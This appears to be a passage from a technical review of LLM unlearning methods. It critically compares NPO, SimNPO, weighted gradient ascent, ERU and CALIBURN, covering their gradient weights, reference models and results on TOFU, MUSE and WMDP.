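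Results on larger forget sets are consistent with this. When the task was to forget 20 or 30 per cent of the authors in the dataset, NPO with a retain loss was the only method to exceed a forget quality of 0.05. At 50 per cent, its forget quality fell to about 0.001 with the default weights. Raising the retain weight to 5 for the 50 per cent task, and to 12 for forgetting 90 per cent, brought forget quality above 0.05 with utility above 0.55. Other methods at the time performed poorly at 10 per cent. The forget quality scores for these large tasks use only the questions from the standard 10 per cent set, as a stand-in for the whole.

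They also tracked the KL divergence between the model's answers on the forget set and those of the initial model, which an earlier method by Chen and Yang had tried to maximize. In the TOFU runs, this divergence exploded under gradient ascent but levelled off at a moderate value under NPO. In the synthetic runs, the best models had moderate values, and both very large and very small values went with worse results, so a larger divergence is not always better.

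### How NPO has fared since

Later tests confirm that NPO is gentler than gradient ascent but also weaker. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two methods' gradients on TOFU and found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more forcefully. In the 2026 rerun by Zare Zade and colleagues, GradDiff's utility was 29 on the 5 per cent task and 50 on the 10 per cent task. NPO with the same retain loss scored 57 on both, still a quarter below the initial model's 76.

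NPO's advantage nearly disappears with real people. In the Llama-3 experiment in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, NPO with a retain loss scored 0.21 on the held-back people and GradDiff scored 0.24, down from 0.61 before unlearning. NPO preserved far more arithmetic ability, scoring 0.69 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against GradDiff's 0.27, but it scored zero on TriviaQA.

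The bounded loss doesn't rule out gibberish either. Qin and colleagues asked an NPO model the same question about an author's award and got a string of "hopefully" and "nor". Gu and colleagues saw repeated symbols when they asked about a withdrawn painkiller. They also gave models multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Models trained with some methods of the gradient-ascent family, in which they include NPO, chose it remarkably often. The rate fell towards chance when they shuffled the options, because the models had been picking a position on the list.

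One experiment in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* isolates the effect of the reference term. The researchers unlearned TOFU authors in ten successive requests of 1 per cent each. They expected NPO to work, since it had unlearned 10 per cent in a single request, but utility dropped to zero within a few requests because the code used the model left by each request as the reference for the next. When the researchers kept the initial model as the reference throughout, utility stabilized.

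The gradient weight suggests why. Each request also lowers the probability of the model's answers about authors who come later. If the reference is the initial model, $r$ therefore starts below 1 for those answers, and NPO's updates are weaker from the outset. If the reference is instead the latest model, $r$ starts at 1 every time, and NPO begins each request at full gradient-ascent strength. Keeping the reference fixed thus restrains forgetting, but the developer must keep a complete copy of the initial model, including all the data that people have asked to have removed.

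## What goes wrong with a fixed reference, and does removing it help?

NPO compares the model in training with the initial model, so how much it slows down on an answer depends on how far that answer's probability has already fallen. Fan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong thing to measure, and call the problem *reference-model bias*. Some answers in a forget set are easy to forget, because the initial model barely learned them and gives them little more probability than the retrained model would. Others are hard, because the initial model has memorized them. Minimizing the NPO loss pushes both kinds away from the initial model, regardless of how much forgetting each requires. In their view, this over-forgets the easy answers and under-forgets the hard ones. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they add that distance from the initial model is a misleading measure of how well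 the model has forgotten each example.

SimNPO, the proposed remedy, drops the reference model and divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Because it makes both changes at once, it is hard to tell which one helps.

### The evidence against the reference

The evidence comes from TOFU's 5 per cent task, where the model must forget 200 answers about ten authors. Fan and colleagues first divided these answers by length. NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. They had expected longer answers to be easier to forget, citing an observation from chatbot training that models tend to write lower-quality text when it is long. That reason doesn't carry over well to TOFU, because the model didn't write these answers. It trained on them for five epochs and gives their tokens an average probability of 0.99.

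The gap is also smaller than it looks, because forget quality is a p-value and each half has only 100 questions. With two samples of that size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test returns 0.58 when the largest distance between the cumulative distributions is 0.11, and 0.81 when it is 0.09. Those distances differ by two questions in a hundred, and the test doesn't detect a difference from the retrained model in either half.

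The effect was much larger in the second experiment. Fan and colleagues split the forget set into two random halves and trained the initial model on the retain set plus one half. They then used each method to unlearn both halves.

| Measure | Initial model | After NPO | After SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, trained half | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Forget quality, unseen half | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
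| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

NPO clearly failed on the trained half. But the forget set was unusual, because the initial model had never seen the other half. NPO scored 0.47 on that unseen half, which shows no sign of the over-forgetting the theory predicts there, although utility did suffer. Strong memorization can't fully explain the failure either, because in the standard version of the task the initial model has memorized all 200 answers and NPO still reaches a forget quality of 0.79. NPO seems to have trouble when a forget set mixes answers the model knows with answers it doesn't.

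The third piece of evidence concerns the gradient weight $W$. In NPO's first epoch, the weights varied a good deal between examples, but most were close to 1, the weight in plain gradient ascent. Over the early epochs, model utility dropped further under NPO than under SimNPO. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* also reports that NPO's average weight on the 5 per cent task fell rapidly from 1 to 0 in a run of about 60 steps. The weight therefore does reduce the updates, but only after the model has taken some steps at nearly full strength.

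### Testing the explanation

Fan and colleagues attribute the failure on the trained half to the formula for the weight. The initial model gives a strongly memorized answer a high probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That probability is in the denominator of $W$, so the answer gets a smaller weight and less of the unlearning effort.

This can't be true at the start of training, when $W=1$ for every answer, memorized or not. A high $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ lowers the weight only if the current probability is held fixed, and at the first step the two probabilities are equal.

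Later the explanation can hold, but only if the probability of the strongly memorized answer has already fallen by a larger factor than that of the weakly memorized one. In an invented example, two answers have 20 tokens each, and the retrained model would give the tokens of both an average probability of 0.20. The first answer starts at 0.90 per token and has fallen to 0.40. The second starts at 0.20 and has fallen to 0.15. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO's weights are now 0.33 for the first answer and 0.72 for the second. The second answer gets the larger weight even though it has already fallen too far, while the first is still well above 0.20.

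That defect is real, so this part of the criticism is sound. But a hard answer can only reach this position after the model has already forgotten much of it, which fits poorly with a forget quality of 0.00.

The gradient that the weight multiplies offers a simpler explanation. Gradient ascent pushes on a token's logit with size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. This is 0.01 for a memorized token with $p = 0.99$ and 0.80 for a token the model never learned, with $p = 0.20$. With all the weights at 1, the push from the unseen half of the forget set is therefore up to 80 times as large as the push from the trained half in the first steps. NPO doesn't correct this imbalance, because the two halves start with the same ratio $r$. If this is what happened, the problem was that the early weights were too equal, not that they favoured the wrong answers.

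The complaint about weights near 1 in the first epoch is less serious when the model has memorized the whole forget set, because $1-p$ is then tiny and even full-strength gradient ascent starts gently. Full-strength ascent does the most harm when the set contains answers that the model hardly knew.

Unequal weights aren't always a fault. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* estimated how much damage unlearning each forget example would do to retained knowledge, by comparing the example's gradient with the gradient on other data. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples that would do little damage. However, many of these examples also contributed little to forgetting, and some damaging examples still got substantial weights.

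### Taking the reference out

The obvious repair is to delete the reference model from the weight by setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}=0$:

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+0}=2$$

The weight is now the same for every answer at every step, so it no longer slows unlearning, and NPO becomes gradient ascent again with a doubled step. (Fan and colleagues give the constant as 1, which doesn't affect the argument.) To slow unlearning, the weight has to compare the current probability with something.

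They found a replacement in *SimPO* (2024), a method for training chatbots on human preferences. DPO scores an answer relative to the reference model, whereas SimPO uses the answer's average log-probability per token under the current model alone. The average matters there because an answer's total log-probability depends heavily on its length. In SimPO's experiments, chatbots trained without this length normalization learned to exploit length, and removing it hurt results more than any other change tested.

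SimNPO puts the same score into the NPO loss. With $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant $\gamma\ge 0$ is a reward margin, normally set to zero. Write $\bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ for the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With $\gamma=0$, the gradient is again the gradient-ascent update times a weight:

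$$W'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

The second factor, the brake, is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the answer and goes to zero as the answer becomes unlikely. The first factor corrects for length. Suppose that a 5-token answer and a 20-token answer both have an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, so $\bar p$ is about 0.90. With $\beta=2.5$, the brake is 0.876 for both, and the weights per token are 0.175 and 0.044. Each token of the longer answer gets a quarter of the weight, but there are four times as many tokens, so the two answers count about equally overall. At NPO's first step, each token gets the same weight regardless of answer length, so the longer answer counts for about four times as much.

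*LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for how precisely unlearning methods find the weights that store a fact, describes the main difference in the same way. NPO's weight depends on a ratio to the reference model, while SimNPO's depends only on the answer's probability under the current model. SimNPO can also be seen as having a fixed reference of 1, because replacing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with 1 in NPO's weight and averaging over the tokens gives SimNPO's weight.

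Removing the reference helps with some answers and hardly affects others. The table uses single-token answers, so length has no effect, and $\beta=2.5$ for both methods. The retrained model would give each answer a probability of 0.20.

| Answer | Initial probability | Current probability | NPO weight | SimNPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized, first step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Memorized, at the retrained level | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
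| Never learned, first step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The two methods are almost the same for the memorized answer, because a reference probability of 0.90 is close to 1. They differ in the last row, where the answer needs no forgetting. NPO still pushes it down at full strength, while SimNPO barely does. With the factor $1-p$ included, the push on this answer is 0.80 under NPO and 0.03 under SimNPO. This is a good reason to expect SimNPO to do better on a forget set in which half of the answers are new to the model, as it did.

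*LACUNA* gives the shrinking weight too much credit when it says the weight prevents over-forgetting. SimNPO's loss, like NPO's, reaches its minimum of zero only when the answer's probability is zero. The weight becomes small near a probability of 0.20 in this example because of the choice of $\beta$, and the retrained model's probability does not appear in the formula. Suppose that an author was born in Paris and the question is what language she writes in. A model that has never heard of her might still say "French" with a probability of 0.80. SimNPO's weight there is 0.73, so it would keep lowering the probability of an ordinary guess.

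### What the reward margin does

In SimPO, the margin is the lead that the preferred answer's score must have over the rejected answer's score before the loss becomes small. SimNPO has no preferred answer, so here the margin demands that the recorded answer itself become less likely. With a margin, the brake becomes

$$\frac{2\,e^{\gamma}\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+e^{\gamma}\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}=\frac{2\,(\bar p/c)^{\beta}}{1+(\bar p/c)^{\beta}},\qquad c=e^{-\gamma/\beta}$$

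So $\gamma$ moves the fixed reference level from 1 down to $c$, which is 0.45 when $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=2$. For the memorized answer in the table, this raises the weight at the retrained level from 0.04 to 0.23, so training pushes more than six times as hard at the point where it should stop.

Fan and colleagues varied $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together on the 5 per cent task. At any fixed $\beta$, a larger margin lowered model utility. When $\gamma$ was too large or $\beta$ too small, forget quality fell towards zero. A margin of zero gave the best balance at every $\beta$ they tried, which is why it is the default. (This margin applies to the average probability of a whole answer. A token margin, the gap between a recorded token and its strongest competitor, is a different quantity.)

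### A test on Markov chains

To control how hard each example was to forget, Fan and colleagues built a small artificial language. Each text was a sequence of states numbered 1 to 10, generated by a Markov chain, so the next state depended only on the current one. Retain sequences moved among states 1 to 3, one group of forget sequences among 4 to 6, and a second group among 7 to 9. A chain could jump outside its group with a probability of 0.2. They trained a four-layer version of GPT-2 on 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 from each forget group, then ran each method on the forget data for 50 steps. They scored the model by the KL divergence between its predictions and the chains' true transition probabilities. A larger divergence meant more forgetting on the forget groups and more damage on the retain data.

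In the first experiment, the second forget group had sequences of length 5 and all other sequences had length 20. A model that had never been trained on the forget data had a divergence of 0.44 on the short group. To reach that level, NPO damaged the retain data more than SimNPO did. In the second experiment, all sequences had length 20, but the initial model had never been trained on the second forget group. For the same damage to the retain data, NPO left a wider gap between the two forget groups than SimNPO did.

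Both results agree with the formulas, and the second is a cleaner test than its TOFU counterpart because the true probabilities are known. The researchers also chose each method's $\beta$ by a search, so the comparison doesn't depend on one bad setting for NPO. But an initial model that has learned one group thoroughly and the other not at all is again the most favourable case for dropping the reference. Real deletion requests concern data that was in the training set, and the differences in memorization would usually be smaller.

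### Results on the benchmarks

Fan and colleagues tuned both methods on TOFU and averaged five runs with Llama-2-7B-chat. SimNPO did better on both of the benchmark's main scores.

| | Forget quality, 5% | Model utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Model utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The initial model's utility was 0.62, so SimNPO appears to have lost no utility on the larger task. Its gain on the smaller task is modest. With 200 questions, p-values of 0.79 and 0.99 correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.065 and 0.045 from the retrained model, and these gaps differ by only four questions.

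Model utility can also stay nearly the same despite a lot of collateral forgetting. On the 5 per cent task, the ROUGE score for answers about retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47 under NPO and to 0.54 under SimNPO. Model utility barely changed because scores on real authors and world facts held up, and the initial model's low scores on some components had already lowered the harmonic mean.

The probabilities on the forget set are harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues label these columns as one minus the score, but they list the collapsed gradient-ascent model at 0.00, which would mean it still recited every answer perfectly. The entries for the unlearned models are most likely the plain scores. If so, the average probability of the recorded answers was 0.06 after NPO and 0.03 after SimNPO, compared with 0.15 for the retrained model. Both methods would then have suppressed the answers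 below the retrained level, and SimNPO would have done so more than NPO, despite its forget quality of 0.99.

SimNPO's sample answers are better than NPO's, but not always coherent. NPO's answers broke off into stray German words such as "Hinweis" or repeated the same statement. SimNPO mostly gave fluent answers with wrong facts, as the retrained model does. Both methods produced "running" over and over in response to a question about the writing style of Raven Marais, an invented author.

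MUSE gives a clearer picture of retained knowledge. The scores are for questions about the retain set, out of 100.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| NPO | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 39.7 | 48.3 |

SimNPO kept twice as much as NPO on Books but only two points more on News, and its PrivLeak was closer to zero on both. The tuning was uneven here because Fan and colleagues searched over SimNPO's settings and picked its best epoch, but took NPO's settings from the benchmark. SimNPO also over-forgot the Harry Potter novels, scoring 0 on questions about them, while the retrained model scored 28.9.

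On the hazardous biology questions in WMDP, NPO and SimNPO both reduced accuracy to 26 per cent, which is about chance. MMLU fell from 0.59 to 0.44 with NPO and to 0.48 with SimNPO. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text and changes only three layers, kept MMLU at 0.57 but removed somewhat less of the hazardous knowledge, leaving 32 per cent accuracy. Fan and colleagues accept that SimNPO still unlearns by driving the model away from its starting state, and that some loss of usefulness comes with this.

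### How much is just length?

SimNPO removes NPO's reference model and divides by answer length. Setting $\beta=0$ helps to separate the effects of these two changes, because it removes the weight that shrinks the gradient as an answer is forgotten. With the usual retain loss, NPO then becomes GradDiff, and SimNPO becomes GradDiff with each forget answer's gradient divided by its length. Neither version contains a reference model, so any difference between them must come from the division by length.

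In the ablation on the 5 per cent task, length-corrected GradDiff had much better forget quality than ordinary GradDiff. Full SimNPO did better still, so the brake helps too. Fan and colleagues say that the length correction also explains why SimNPO beats NPO. They show the comparison only as a plot, but even exact figures wouldn't show what share of SimNPO's advantage comes from the length correction. Going from NPO to SimNPO changes both the length correction and the reference, and none of the four methods in the plot changes only one of them while keeping the brake.

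Length probably accounts for most of the gain on standard TOFU. The initial model, which serves as the reference, gives the forget answers an average token probability of 0.99. For a 50-token answer with $\beta=0.1$, replacing the reference probability with 1 therefore changes $\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta$ only from 0.95 to 1, which hardly affects the weight. Answer length affects it far more. NPO sums the log-ratios over all the tokens, so its weight depends on the average log-ratio per token with $\beta|y|$ in place of $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO's weight falls about as sharply per token as SimNPO's does with $\beta=2.5$ for a 25-token answer, or with $\beta=0.5$ for a 5-token answer.

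Fan and colleagues also offer a rough calculation of what this does to speed. They follow a single answer, assume that its average log-probability responds linearly to the weights, and treat the reference probability as 1. The number of NPO steps needed to halve the average token probability is then about

$$\frac{2^{\beta|y|}-1}{2\beta|y|^2\,\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For SimNPO, the number doesn't depend on length. They conclude that NPO forgets long answers faster than short ones, but this assumes that $\beta|y|$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives $0.083/\eta$ for 5 tokens, $0.038/\eta$ for 20 tokens and $0.199/\eta$ for 80. Longer answers go faster only up to about 23 tokens, after which the brake slows them down again. TOFU's answers are full sentences, and the one about where the invented author Hina Ameen studied is already 25 words long. So the calculation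 supports the claim that NPO treats different lengths unequally, but not the claim that it always favours long answers.

A developer can also fix the length problem while keeping the reference model. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* applied NPO's weight to each token separately, comparing that token's current probability with its initial one, so the length of the answer no longer affects the weight. On the 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B, model utility was 0.63, the same as before unlearning, compared with 0.53 under ordinary NPO. Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can complete when given the beginning, also improved, rising from 0.17 to 0.50 on retained answers and falling from 0.08 to 0.02 on forgotten ones.

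This suggests that NPO's trouble comes largely from summing over whole answers. But forget quality fell sharply to about $10^{-14}$, the initial model's level. Since the model could hardly complete any forgotten answers, it had probably overshot the retrained model. Weighting tokens separately protected retained knowledge but still set no point at which forgetting should stop.

### Comparisons by other researchers

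Other groups have not consistently reproduced SimNPO's lead on TOFU. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse for Llama-2-7B on the 5 per cent task, with a forget quality of 0.052 for NPO and 0.00012 for SimNPO. These scores correspond to maximum gaps of about 0.135 and 0.22 from the retrained model, a bigger difference than the one Fan and colleagues reported in SimNPO's favour. SimNPO preserved more of the retained answers (an extraction strength of 0.68, against 0.58 for NPO) but also left more of the answers it was meant to forget (0.20 against 0.11). On the 10 per cent task it did worse than NPO at both retaining and forgetting.

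On WMDP, Yang and colleagues found SimNPO more aggressive than NPO. SimNPO cut biology accuracy from 65 to 35 per cent and MMLU from 59 to 34, while NPO cut them only to 53 and 56. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, measured higher MMLU after SimNPO (49.5) than after NPO (43.7), which agrees with the original paper. Evidently, the learning rate, $\beta$ and the retain weight can change which method looks gentler.

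The gap on TOFU disappears in one recent comparison. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested both methods in the OpenUnlearning framework, and both had forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999 on all three sizes of forget set.

The best independent evidence for SimNPO comes from Dorna and colleagues, who gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on Llama-3.2-1B. They combined four measures of memorization into a score that rises as memorization falls. SimNPO scored 0.32, close to the retrained model's 0.31, and kept its utility intact, while NPO over-forgot, with a score of 0.52.

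But SimNPO may have stopped there by luck. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of this score and utility, which favoured more forgetting even beyond the retrained level. SimNPO already had the maximum utility score, so a setting that forgot more without harming the model would have been chosen. Apparently none of the settings they tried did so. SimNPO therefore forgets more weakly within that range, and this happened to be the right strength for this task.

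In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested models on the harder task of forgetting real facts learned in pretraining. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every rewording of the question. With Phi-3 Mini on a benchmark about famous people, the two methods were close, with SimNPO leaving 43 per cent of the forget questions answerable and NPO leaving 50 per cent. Another language model rated both unlearned models' answers to general requests nearly as good as the initial model's.

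The second test used 100 questions on minor historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the eruption of Krakatoa, with Llama-3.2-3B. The initial model could answer 76 per cent of them in at least one wording. SimNPO should have the advantage when a model's knowledge is uneven like this. After unlearning, NPO left 6 per cent answerable and SimNPO left 32. SimNPO also did more damage to the model's ordinary answers, which became highly repetitive. Its win rate against the initial model was 0.10, compared with 0.27 for NPO, where 0.50 would mean equal quality. SimNPO did retain somewhat more knowledge, answering 50 per cent of the retain questions correctly against NPO's 45. Singh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and the retain weight for each method, so a better $\beta$ might have helped SimNPO.

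## Can the reference adapt during training instead of staying fixed?

NPO strongly suppresses answers to which the initial model gave low probability, because it measures every answer relative to that model. SimNPO avoids this by measuring every answer relative to the same constant. As a compromise, some later methods give each example its own reference, which changes as the model changes. One approach blends the two kinds of reward, and another computes the reference from the current model alone.

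### Blending the two rewards

The reward in these losses is the score inside the sigmoid. For NPO it is the log-ratio to the initial model, and for SimNPO it is the average log-probability per token. Sui, Ren and colleagues (2025) call both rewards rigid in *Elastic Robust Unlearning of Specific Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They repeat Fan and colleagues' criticism that NPO's gradient weights don't slow the early steps, so training starts out like gradient ascent and damages the model. They object to SimNPO's reference-free reward because a constant offset ignores the differences between examples. Their method, ERU, combines the two rewards with weights that change during training, puts the result into the NPO loss and normalizes it by length.

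A blend changes little in the early steps if the model has memorized the forget set. At the first step, NPO's log-ratio is exactly zero, and SimNPO's average log-probability is close to zero when the tokens have probabilities around 0.99. Any average of the two is then also near zero, so the gradient weight starts near full strength. The blend can help more on answers that the initial model hardly knew, where the two rewards differ.

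Sui and colleagues report that ERU improves on the second-best method by 9 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the elastic reward, because ERU also trains the model to resist attempts to recover the forgotten knowledge. It also doesn't show whether ERU avoids suppressing knowledge below the retrained level, since WMDP has no retrained model for comparison.

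ERU's complaint about the constant offset closely resembles one that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, made about chatbot training. ERU's abstract and conference slides don't name AlphaDPO, so a debt is likely but unconfirmed. AlphaDPO replaces DPO's reference model with

$$\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ U(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

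where $U$ is a uniform distribution and $\alpha$ sets how much the ratio counts. With $\alpha=0$ this is SimPO, which Wu and colleagues interpret as DPO with a uniform reference. With a larger $\alpha$, each pair of answers gets its own margin, which grows as training moves the pair further apart than it was under the initial model. The optimizer treats $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, a device known as *stop-gradient*.

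In Wu and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B, the adaptive reference raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 55.6 to 58.7 per cent. Without the stop-gradient, the win rate fell to 2.7 per cent. They also tried a simpler reference that used only the current model's probability, which gave 57.2 per cent, about half of the gain. Using only the initial model's probability gave 56.3 per cent, and so did using its inverse, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to which responses the initial model assigns high probability.

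AlphaDPO's rule would need changing before it could restrain forgetting. Suppose we put $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the NPO loss as it stands, for a single-token answer, with $U$ set to 1 to match SimNPO's default. (This is AlphaDPO's rule in NPO, not ERU's loss.) The gradient weight becomes

$$2\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[(1-\alpha)\log\pi_\theta+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

At the first step, this weight equals SimNPO's up to overall scale. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight falls more slowly than SimNPO's, and at $\alpha=1$ it doesn't fall at all. A margin that grows with progress helps strengthen a preference between two answers, but in unlearning it would prolong the suppression of answers that have already lost most of their probability.

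### Where the excess comes from

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* approaches the problem from the gradient and arrives at an adaptive weight without any reference model. Its diagnostic tool, the *G-effect*, follows from a standard approximation. Let $R$ be the prediction loss on some data and $\mathcal L$ the unlearning objective. After one training step of size $\eta$, the loss on that data is about

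$$R(\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L)\ \approx\ R(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla R\cdot\nabla\mathcal L$$

The G-effect is the dot product $\nabla R\cdot\nabla\mathcal L$. When it is negative, a gradient descent step on $\mathcal L$ makes the model worse on the data used to compute $R$, which is intended on the forget set but harmful on any other data.

The paper measured the G-effect at each step on TOFU's 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about zero to −350,000, and its curve on other data had a similar size and shape. Far more of the change occurred in the early layers than in the middle and late ones. Later in the run the values returned towards zero, but the model had not recovered, because the effects accumulate from step to step. The worst damage came between steps 20 and 40.

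The paper blames a factor it calls *inverse confidence*. For a token with probability $p$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

The factor $1/p$ is 1.1 at a probability of 0.90, 5 at 0.20 and 1,000 at 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore seems to concentrate on the tokens it has already suppressed.

This explains only part of the collapse, because $\nabla p$ shrinks at the same time. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $p(1-p)$, and multiplying it by $1/p$ leaves $1-p$, the usual size of the gradient in gradient ascent. That gradient can't exceed 1, so it can't by itself produce a G-effect in the hundreds of thousands, and other gradients must have grown too. One of them is probably $\nabla R$, since the loss on other data becomes steep once the model's predictions start to break down.

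The remedy, *weighted gradient ascent* (WGA), multiplies each token's update by $p^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a new setting unrelated to AlphaDPO's. If $\alpha=1$, the weight cancels the inverse confidence exactly:

$$p\cdot\nabla\log p=\nabla p$$

Training then takes the same steps as minimizing the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. A sum of probabilities can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the probabilities approach zero. A larger $\alpha$ makes the updates shrink sooner. With $\alpha=5$, the setting used on the smaller TOFU tasks, the weight is 0.59 at a probability of 0.90, 0.03 at 0.50 and 0.0003 at 0.20.

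With $\alpha=0.5$, the G-effect stayed in the hundreds, and the damage to performance on other data was much smaller than the effect on the forget set. The paper describes the mechanism as a form of early stopping. It also reports that plain gradient ascent could do more good than harm if the extent of unlearning was controlled.

On the 5 per cent task with Llama-2-7B and a KL retain loss, the two methods compare like this.

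| | Initial | NPO | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model utility | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Extraction strength, retained answers | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Extraction strength, forgotten answers | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| Forget quality | $10^{-14}$ | $5\times10^{-5}$ | $8\times10^{-8}$ |

WGA protected retained knowledge far better, but its behaviour on the forget set was further from the retrained model's. This failure doesn't occur with every model. With the smaller Phi-1.5, WGA's forget quality on the same task was 0.27, compared with 0.0004 for NPO. The Llama-2 failure arises partly because the paper's goal is to erase targeted knowledge as completely as possible instead of imitating a retrained model. The paper says the two goals should agree in most cases and treats the Llama-2 result as an anomaly. That result is still a failure for a person who wants no trace of their data left, including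 the trace that unusual ignorance would leave.

### Comparing a token with its own complement

*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), first released as CATNIP, produces nearly the same weight while keeping the form of a preference loss. For each token, it replaces the reference model's probability with one minus the current model's probability.

They begin with a question about two models: given a forget text, which of them more probably produced it? Training minimizes the probability that the answer is the current model. Let $z$ be the current model's probability for a recorded token and $q$ the probability under the other model. The loss for that token is

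$$-\log\left(1-\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{z}{q}\Big)\right)=\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{z}{q}\Big)^{\beta}\right)$$

If $q$ comes from the initial model, this is NPO applied to one token, up to a constant factor. Yang, Zhong and colleagues repeat Fan and colleagues' argument that such a $q$ gives weak updates where the initial model is confident. Again, this can't be true at the first step, when $z=q$ for every token. They also object that the comparison becomes less informative for training as the model moves away from its starting point.

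To get the gradient, hold $q$ constant and differentiate the loss with respect to $\log z$:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\left(1+\Big(\frac{z}{q}\Big)^{\beta}\right)=\beta\,\frac{(z/q)^\beta}{1+(z/q)^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log z=\beta\,\frac{z^\beta}{z^\beta+q^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log z$$

CALIBURN now sets $q=1-z$, with a stop-gradient so that the optimizer still treats it as a constant. The gradient weight is

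$$w=\frac{\beta\,z^\beta}{z^\beta+(1-z)^\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ the denominator is $z+(1-z)=1$, so the weight is $z$. A token with a probability of 0.90 gets a weight of 0.90, and one that has fallen to 0.001 gets 0.001. WGA with $\alpha=1$ uses the same weight. CALIBURN then differs only in averaging over the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't dominate.

The Tolvik example shows how the pressure changes. The push on the logit of "historical" is the gradient weight times $1-z$.

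| Model | Probability of "historical" | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | CALIBURN, $\beta=1$ | CALIBURN, $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Under-forgotten | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 2.21 |
| Retrained | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
| Over-forgotten | 0.001 | 0.67 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

With $\beta=1$, the push at the retrained level is still stronger than it was at the start, but it then fades in proportion to the probability. With $\beta=6$, the weight drops sharply as the probability falls past 0.50, where a token is as likely as all its alternatives combined, and training on the token nearly stops somewhat below that.

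This comes closer to a stopping point than anything in NPO, but it is set at the same probability for every token. The retrained model might give an invented surname a probability of 0.0001 and a grammatical word like "writes" a probability of 0.99. If unlearning weakens around one half, it stops lowering the surname's probability too early, while "writes" gets the full weight even though the model has no reason to forget it.

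Yang, Zhong and colleagues find that CALIBURN preserves grammar. In one case study, it reduced the probability of "Snape" by 90 per cent and that of "in" by only 0.3 per cent, whereas NPO reduced the probability of "Snape" by less than 1 per cent. But the initial model gave both words probabilities above 0.99, so the confidence weight can't have distinguished them. Ordinary words probably stay likely because many other contexts support them. Some still became less likely, with the probability of "us" falling by 16 per cent and that of "as" by 14 per cent.

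### Results without retain data

The main experiments use no retain loss, which makes them a hard test for any method of limiting over-forgetting. For the Harry Potter task, Yang, Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the text of the novels and scored its answers to the MUSE questions and 400 additional ones. For WMDP, they used Zephyr-7B and changed only selected layers. Each task has its own MMLU column, and all scores are out of 100.

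| | Harry Potter | MMLU | WMDP biology | MMLU | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.0 | 60.5 | 63.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 48.8 |
| NPO | 25.2 | 54.8 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 36.9 | 55.3 |
| SimNPO | 6.9 | 51.8 | 27.1 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
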